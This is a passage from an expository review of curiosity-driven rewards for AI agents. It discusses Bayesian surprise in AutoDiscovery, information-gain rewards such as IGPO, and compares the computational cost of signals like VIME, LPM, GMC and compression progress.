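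The successor also has an advantage in this comparison because it filters candidates with the same kind of informed prior that later determines its score. Nobody checked whether the additional surprises also surprised people. The filter can also discard valuable experiments. If earlier findings raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.9, the system would never run a next experiment that would show the opposite, even though the result would be very surprising. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses that deserve another look.

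### Surprise without learning

A system can record a surprise even when the language model's belief hasn't changed, and the simplest cause is chance. If a model answers "true" half the time both before and after an experiment, AutoDiscovery's original rule records a surprise in 39% of cases with 10 questions in each round. Asking many more questions would lower this only to about 25%, because the share of "true" answers can still fall on either side of one half. Rewards that grow with the size of the change reduce this problem, since most accidental changes are small.

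The model may also react to evidence that is uninformative on balance. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. Its stated belief in this was 0.96, but fell to 0.51 after it was shown 25 facts in favour and 25 against, about where it would be with no prior opinion. Pooling these answers with the earlier ones gave 0.74, which the researchers present as a reason for pooling. But if a hypothesis is either true or false, equally strong facts on both sides cancel out, and Bayes' rule would leave the belief at 0.96, so pooling removes only about half the error.

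Newer models are better at updating their beliefs on evidence. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared language models with an exact Bayesian calculation in invented worlds, where a model had to classify fictional proteins from a series of measurements. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the correct posterior and stayed consistent over more than ten observations, and with code they could closely approximate posteriors that have no exact formula. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also found that larger and more capable models update more consistently, even without special training.

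However, updating correctly doesn't make the prior accurate. Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior themselves, whereas AutoDiscovery takes it from the model. A model is miscalibrated if, for example, the hypotheses to which it gives a probability of 75% are true more or less often than that. Suppose a model gives a probability of 75% to each of 100 hypotheses, but only 40 are true. Conclusive experiments would produce 60 surprises, compared with 25 for a well-calibrated model. Most of the additional surprises reflect the same overconfidence, which a model with a fixed prior never corrects.

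In AutoDiscovery's experiments, more of the surprises were shifts from belief to disbelief than the reverse. Overconfidence would produce this pattern, but so would proposing mainly hypotheses that the model rates as probably true.

### Surprising, true and important

Even a well-calibrated model is surprised by flukes. Suppose it doubts each of 100 hypotheses, of which 5 are true, and its tests detect 80% of real effects but also report an effect in 5% of cases where there is none. It will get about four correct confirmations and five false ones, and all nine will look like surprises. A search that runs 500 experiments on one dataset has many chances to find such flukes. It may also build on them, because later experiments on the same data can find the same chance pattern again.

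Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged about 98% to be valid and correctly implemented. This shows that the code tested what it was supposed to, but not that the findings would hold in new data. They warn that the system may produce spurious findings without human oversight.

Surprise is also a poor guide to importance. In the study of human judgements, people rated discoveries made with Bayesian surprise as the reward at 0.73 for interest and 0.79 for usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Discoveries made with the other three rewards were rated 0.73 to 0.76 for interest and 0.78 to 0.80 for usefulness.

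Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *StatefulDiscovery*, give an example from a hurricane dataset that researchers have used to ask whether storms with feminine names kill more people. One of AutoDiscovery's highest-scoring results concerned a U-shaped relation between the femininity of a storm's name and property damage. The model's belief in this relation fell from 0.73 to 0.26, so the high score came from the failure of a rather arbitrary hypothesis that AutoDiscovery had generated itself. Chen and colleagues' system, which tracks competing explanations, proposed that the link between names and deaths came from a period when all storms had female names and several were catastrophic. They conclude that AutoDiscovery measures "a model-belief update, not necessarily a scientific surprise".

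They also compared the systems on 40 datasets, with a budget of 40 code runs each. Another language model judged whether each claim was well supported and whether it added to understanding.

| System | Claims | Well supported and valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent with the same language model | 381 | 47 (12.3%) |
| AutoDiscovery | 387 | 36 (9.3%) |
| StatefulDiscovery | 261 | 64 (24.5%) |

The gap between AutoDiscovery and the plain agent is small enough to be due to chance. The test came from the designers of a rival system, and 40 runs give a tree search little opportunity to use earlier results. Still, the test provides no evidence that pursuing surprise leads to better claims.

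Scientists who use AutoDiscovery treat its results as leads. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which helped develop the system, released it as an experimental tool in February 2026. Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* describes an economist, Sanchaita Hazra, who was studying how academics edit text written by AI. The system found that authors with doctorates edited the text more than authors with lower degrees. Hazra hadn't been looking for this difference, and she later confirmed it independently. An oncology research team is testing the system's suggestions about melanoma and breast cancer in follow-up studies.

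### Rewards for approaching a known answer

Bayesian surprise rewards a change of belief in any direction, including away from the truth. If the system already knows the truth, it can reward only changes in the right direction. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, did this for language models that answer questions by searching the web over several turns. The method, IGPO, works on training questions with known answers:

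reward for a turn = score of the correct answer after the turn − its score before the turn

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the correct answer. If the score goes from 0.10 to 0.30, then 0.25, then 0.60 over three searches, the rewards are 0.20, −0.05 and 0.35. They add up to the total improvement of 0.50, so the agent can't earn more by losing and regaining the answer. The agent's final answer earns a separate reward based on its word overlap with the correct answer.

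A model rewarded only for its final answer learns nothing from a question when all its attempts fail or all succeed, as in the reasoning training described earlier. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on seven sets of questions. Its average word-matching score was 51.9 with only the final-answer reward, 52.8 with only the rewards for turns, and 58.7 with both. For a 3-billion-parameter model, adding the rewards for turns raised the score from 32.3 to 47.6. The smaller model gained more because all its attempts at a question failed more often.

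IGPO's reward is related to information gain, as its name suggests. If the reward were the rise in the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, and the agent's beliefs followed Bayes' rule and matched how often answers are correct, the average reward would equal the information gain about the answer. But an agent can calculate its expected information gain without knowing the answer, whereas IGPO needs the answer for every reward. Using the answer keeps the agent from being drawn to noise, since a page of random text doesn't bring the model closer to the correct answer on average. It also means the agent can't use the reward to explore a question nobody has answered. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method in open-ended settings.

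The reward also does not show what caused the improvement. Each turn includes the agent's reasoning and the search results, so a lucky guess in the reasoning could raise the score without any new evidence. *CIGPO* (2026), which uses a related reward, reports an average total gain of 4.06 when the agent answered correctly and 2.10 when it answered wrongly, but warns that the questions with higher gains may have been easier. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the gain to decide which unfinished searches to extend, which also requires the correct answer.

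*InfoPO* (2026) comes closer to curiosity. It hides the feedback from a turn, measures how much this changes the agent's next action, and rewards the agent for feedback that changes it. This reward doesn't require a correct answer. On average, it equals the mutual information between the feedback and the next action, so an agent could score well by asking for a random number and repeating it, as in the noisy-television problem. InfoPO also rewards the agent for completing the task, which gives it a reason to ask for something more useful.

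## What the signals cost to compute

AutoDiscovery queries its language model 60 times to score one hypothesis, 30 times before the experiment and 30 times after it. Surprisal takes far less computation, because the agent runs its world model once on the current state and action (a forward pass) and then checks the probability the model assigned to the observation that followed.

Signals that measure learning need more computation because they compare two states of the learner or two models. Some also need a backward pass through the network to find the gradient. The table shows the computation needed for one reward, excluding the training of the world model.

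| Signal | Extra models | Passes per transition | Extra memory | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | none | 1 forward | none | none |
| Exact Bayesian surprise | one per hypothesis | 1 check per remaining hypothesis | a probability per hypothesis | none |
| VIME | none | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 number per weight | none |
| Disagreement among five networks | 4 | 5 forward | 4 networks | none; available before acting |
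| Learning progress over k updates | k older copies | 2 forward | k networks | k updates |
| Learning progress monitoring (LPM) | 1 error model | 2 forward | error model, queue of errors | until the queue fills |
| Gradient-momentum coupling (GMC) | none | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 numbers per weight | a first batch |
| Sum over the future, in-context learner | none | 1 rereading of the later episode | the episode | end of the episode |
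| Compression progress on the whole history | 1 older copy | 2 forward per stored transition | the whole history | until the new model has trained |
| Change in success rate on a task | none | none | recent scores for each task | dozens of attempts per task |

### Exact beliefs

An exact Bayesian agent has to update the probability of every hypothesis it considers. Mastermind with six colours and four places has 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 possible codes. After each guess, the agent checks every remaining code and removes those that would have produced different feedback. If 162 codes remain after the first guess, the probability of each has risen eightfold, and the Bayesian surprise is 3 bits.

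Each added place multiplies the number of codes by six. The seven-place game that Elmoznino and colleagues used is still manageable. At a million codes per second, checking all the codes once would take a minute with ten places and 116 years with twenty.

Finding the most informative guess takes longer than scoring one, because the agent has to work out what feedback every code would produce for each possible guess. This takes 1.7 million comparisons for codes with four places and 78 billion for codes with seven. Elmoznino and colleagues avoid this search by training a policy to choose the guesses.

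They also used the exact calculation only in the version of the game without noise. When one colour is unreliable, feedback that seems to contradict a code no longer rules it out. The agent would have to consider which colour is unreliable and what might have replaced it in each guess.

Enumerating every possible model is infeasible when the model is a neural network. The world model that Houthooft and colleagues used for MountainCar has one layer of 32 units and about 260 weights. If each weight could take only ten values, there would be about 10^260 possible networks. Bayes' rule divides by the average probability of the observation across all of them, weighted by the agent's belief in each. With continuous weights, this average is an integral over about 260 dimensions, which in general can't be computed exactly.

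Two counts describe everything an agent has learned about a coin of unknown bias, but its exact belief about a network's weights can't be stored compactly, because the effect of one weight depends on the values of the others. VIME ignores these dependencies, so its belief about the weights of its HalfCheetah model takes only about 14,000 numbers. Recording how each pair of weights varies together would take about 26 million. More computing power might not help for some classes of worlds, since *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) finds limits on the computability of scores for exploration.

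### The speed test of VIME

VIME still needs a separate gradient for every transition it rewards. In most of its tasks, each round of training collected 5,000 transitions, so computing the rewards took 5,000 gradients. Training the world model took only 500 steps per round, each using the average gradient of a small batch.

Achiam and Sastry explain that computing many separate gradients was slow in 2017 because software could not do it efficiently in parallel, although it could run many forward passes at once. They estimate that if a computer can run k forward passes at once, surprisal's speed advantage approaches a factor of 2k as the batch grows.

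The advantage they measured was much smaller. They timed the methods on HalfCheetah, using a laptop with a four-core processor, and averaged five runs.

| Agent | Initialisation | Time to 15 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| VIME | 3 min 52 s | 6 min 21 s |
| Surprisal | 30 s | 3 min 23 s |
| No bonus | 13 s | 1 min 51 s |

VIME added 270 seconds to the running time of an agent without a bonus, and surprisal added 92. Achiam and Sastry base their claim of a threefold speedup on these added times. Surprisal still raised the running time by 83%, because it requires training a world model, which the agent without a bonus does not have.

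The claim depends on whether the times to 15 iterations include initialisation, which is unclear from the paper. If they do, initialisation accounts for 61% of VIME's time, and the 15 iterations alone would have taken 2 minutes 29 seconds with VIME and 2 minutes 53 seconds with surprisal. It seems unlikely that surprisal was slower, since Achiam and Sastry report that the two world models took about equally long to train, and VIME's rewards take more work to compute. The times therefore probably exclude initialisation. Either way, an agent initialises only once, so VIME's initialisation time matters little in a long run.

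The test is also old, and current software can compute separate gradients in parallel, as *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026) does for a different purpose. Processing L examples at once is faster but requires holding L times as many intermediate results in memory. If gradients could run in parallel as widely as forward passes, then by Achiam and Sastry's formula VIME's rewards would take only about twice as long to compute as surprisal.

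Avoiding computing the gradient also saves time. Xu, McCane and Szymanski (2019), in *VASE*, keep a belief over the network's weights, as VIME does, but draw ten networks from it and average their surprisal. This takes ten forward passes and no backward pass, and it ran much faster than VIME in their MountainCar test. The agent also did better than one rewarded for plain surprisal on all five tasks with sparse rewards.

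Xu and colleagues prove that this average equals surprisal plus a Bayesian surprise with prior and posterior swapped. They also subtract a term for the agent's overall uncertainty, but at any given moment that term is the same for every transition. The drawback of the saving in computation is therefore that the agent still gets more reward for each frame of static than for a predictable picture, even after it has learned that the screen shows static.

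### Running times from 2026

Blad and colleagues measured how much computing time GMC adds to a complete agent in the rooms-and-doors test. On one graphics processor, the agent ran at about 3,000 steps per second without a bonus, 2,600 with a bonus for prediction error, and 2,500 with GMC as the bonus. At these speeds, the six-room task, which lasted 20 million steps, would take about 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2 hours. Although GMC needs a gradient for every example, it would take only about five minutes longer than the prediction-error bonus.

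How a signal is implemented can affect computing time more than which signal is used. In the image-classifier test, most runs took about 30 minutes, but those using the squared size of the gradient over all weights as the reward took about 90. GMC also uses the gradient of every weight, but without this slowdown. Blad and colleagues expect that rewriting GMC with the software's built-in functions would make its remaining overhead negligible, but they haven't timed such a version.

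Each member of an ensemble has to be trained, so five full-sized world models take about five times as much computation and memory as one, unless they share some layers. Plan2Explore and conditional information gain (CIG) need less because they add five small networks to a single large world model. Joseph and colleagues call the overhead of their intrinsic rewards "negligible" compared with the rest of the agent, which took about 20 hours per run on one graphics processor.

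The reported figures compare CIG with Plan2Explore. Both methods use the ensemble, so the comparison doesn't show how much computation the ensemble itself adds. CIG needed less than 1% more arithmetic than Plan2Explore but took around 10% longer, or roughly two hours of a 20-hour run. Counting operations can therefore underestimate the added running time. The full set of experiments took about 8,400 hours of processor time.

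Hou and colleagues call the computation LPM needs "modest" and say that ensembles need significantly more, but they base this on the number of networks and give no running times. The network sizes give their claim some support. In the handwritten-digit test, the world model had about 3.1 million weights and the error model about 240,000, so storing the error model took about 8% of the space needed for a copy of the world model. Unlike a copy, however, the error model needs its own training.

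Stored copies of the model can take up a lot of memory when the agent measures progress over several updates. To compare the current model with the one from ten updates ago after every update, the agent has to keep all ten earlier versions. The γ-progress method replaces them with one running average.

A signal that takes longer to compute can still save time overall if the agent needs fewer steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM needed less than half as many steps to score as random network distillation did, so it would have scored sooner even if each step had taken twice as long.

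### Rereading the past

In-context learners need no weight updates while the agent explores, but they have to reprocess the trajectory. The sum-over-the-future reward compares predictions made when an observation is in the input with those made when it is masked. The unmasked predictions can be reused for every reward in the episode, but each masked observation needs a separate pass. An episode of 26 measurements, the length Elmoznino and colleagues used for learning unknown functions, requires 325 masked predictions, and an episode of 1,000 would require about 500,000.

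The rewards also arrive only after the episode ends. Elmoznino and colleagues say an agent with one long lifetime instead of separate episodes would need shortcuts, such as scoring a random sample of later observations or looking only a limited number of steps ahead.

Most of the computation for learning moves to the period before exploration starts. For the same task, a 12-layer transformer was trained for a million steps on batches of 128 sampled functions, or 128 million functions in total. This training is worthwhile only if the agent will explore many environments of the same kind.

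Compression progress has a similar problem that lasts for the agent's whole life, because each comparison of the old and new models covers the whole history. After t steps, one comparison takes 2t predictions. If the agent makes a comparison at every step of a lifetime of T steps, the total is

2 × (1 + 2 + … + T) = T × (T + 1)

A life ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many predictions. At a million predictions per second, the comparisons take one second for a life of 1,000 steps, 12 days for a million steps, and more than three years for ten million. Computing surprisal for ten million steps would take ten seconds. These figures don't include the time to train the new models.

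An agent can halve the work by saving the old model's score on each transition. Comparing its models only once every 1,000 steps cuts the total work by a factor of about 1,000, but the total still grows with the square of the agent's lifetime. Testing on a limited store of experience keeps each comparison from growing. VIME's store for most tasks held 100,000 transitions, so one full comparison would take 200,000 predictions however long the agent lived. But the agent could then fail to detect that it had forgotten something no longer in the store.

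An exact Bayesian agent can calculate its compression progress from its old and new beliefs alone, without rereading its history. VIME doesn't reread its history either, but its reward only approximates compression progress.

### Waiting for progress to show

Learning progress also takes experience to measure. An agent can compute surprisal after a single transition, but it can't tell from one success or failure whether it is getting better at a task. LPM doesn't have to wait long, because its queue holds only 100 errors in the maze test, where an episode lasted 50,000 steps. A teacher that measures success rates has to wait much longer.

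Suppose a learner's success rate on a task rises from 30% to 50%. If the teacher compares n earlier attempts with n later ones, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n] = √(0.46 / n)

The teacher needs 46 attempts in each group, or 92 in total, for the improvement of 0.2 to be twice the standard error. Smaller improvements take far more attempts. A rise from 45% to 50% would require about 800 in each group, or 1,600 in total.

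The teacher needs 92 attempts to measure progress once on each task it tracks separately. That comes to nearly 10,000 attempts for the 107 Minecraft items described earlier. For the 25,000 goals in MAGELLAN's text world, it comes to 2.3 million, more than four times as many as the learner made in all its training. On a real robot that needs a minute per attempt, measuring progress once on 20 tasks would take 31 hours.

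The attempts are not wasted if the learner improves while making them, but many go to tasks that turn out to be trivial or impossible. The measurement is also out of date by the time it is complete, because it averages over a period in which the learner was changing. Blad and colleagues' simplest progress signal, the change in a group's average loss, has the same weakness because it needs two completed rounds of training to produce its first value.

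MAGELLAN shortens the wait for progress estimates by sharing results between similar goals. To estimate progress on all 25,000 goals, its language model makes two predictions per goal, or 50,000 in total, and the learner needs no further attempts. Using computation in place of attempts is worthwhile when attempts are slow or expensive, but only if the model can tell which goals are alike.
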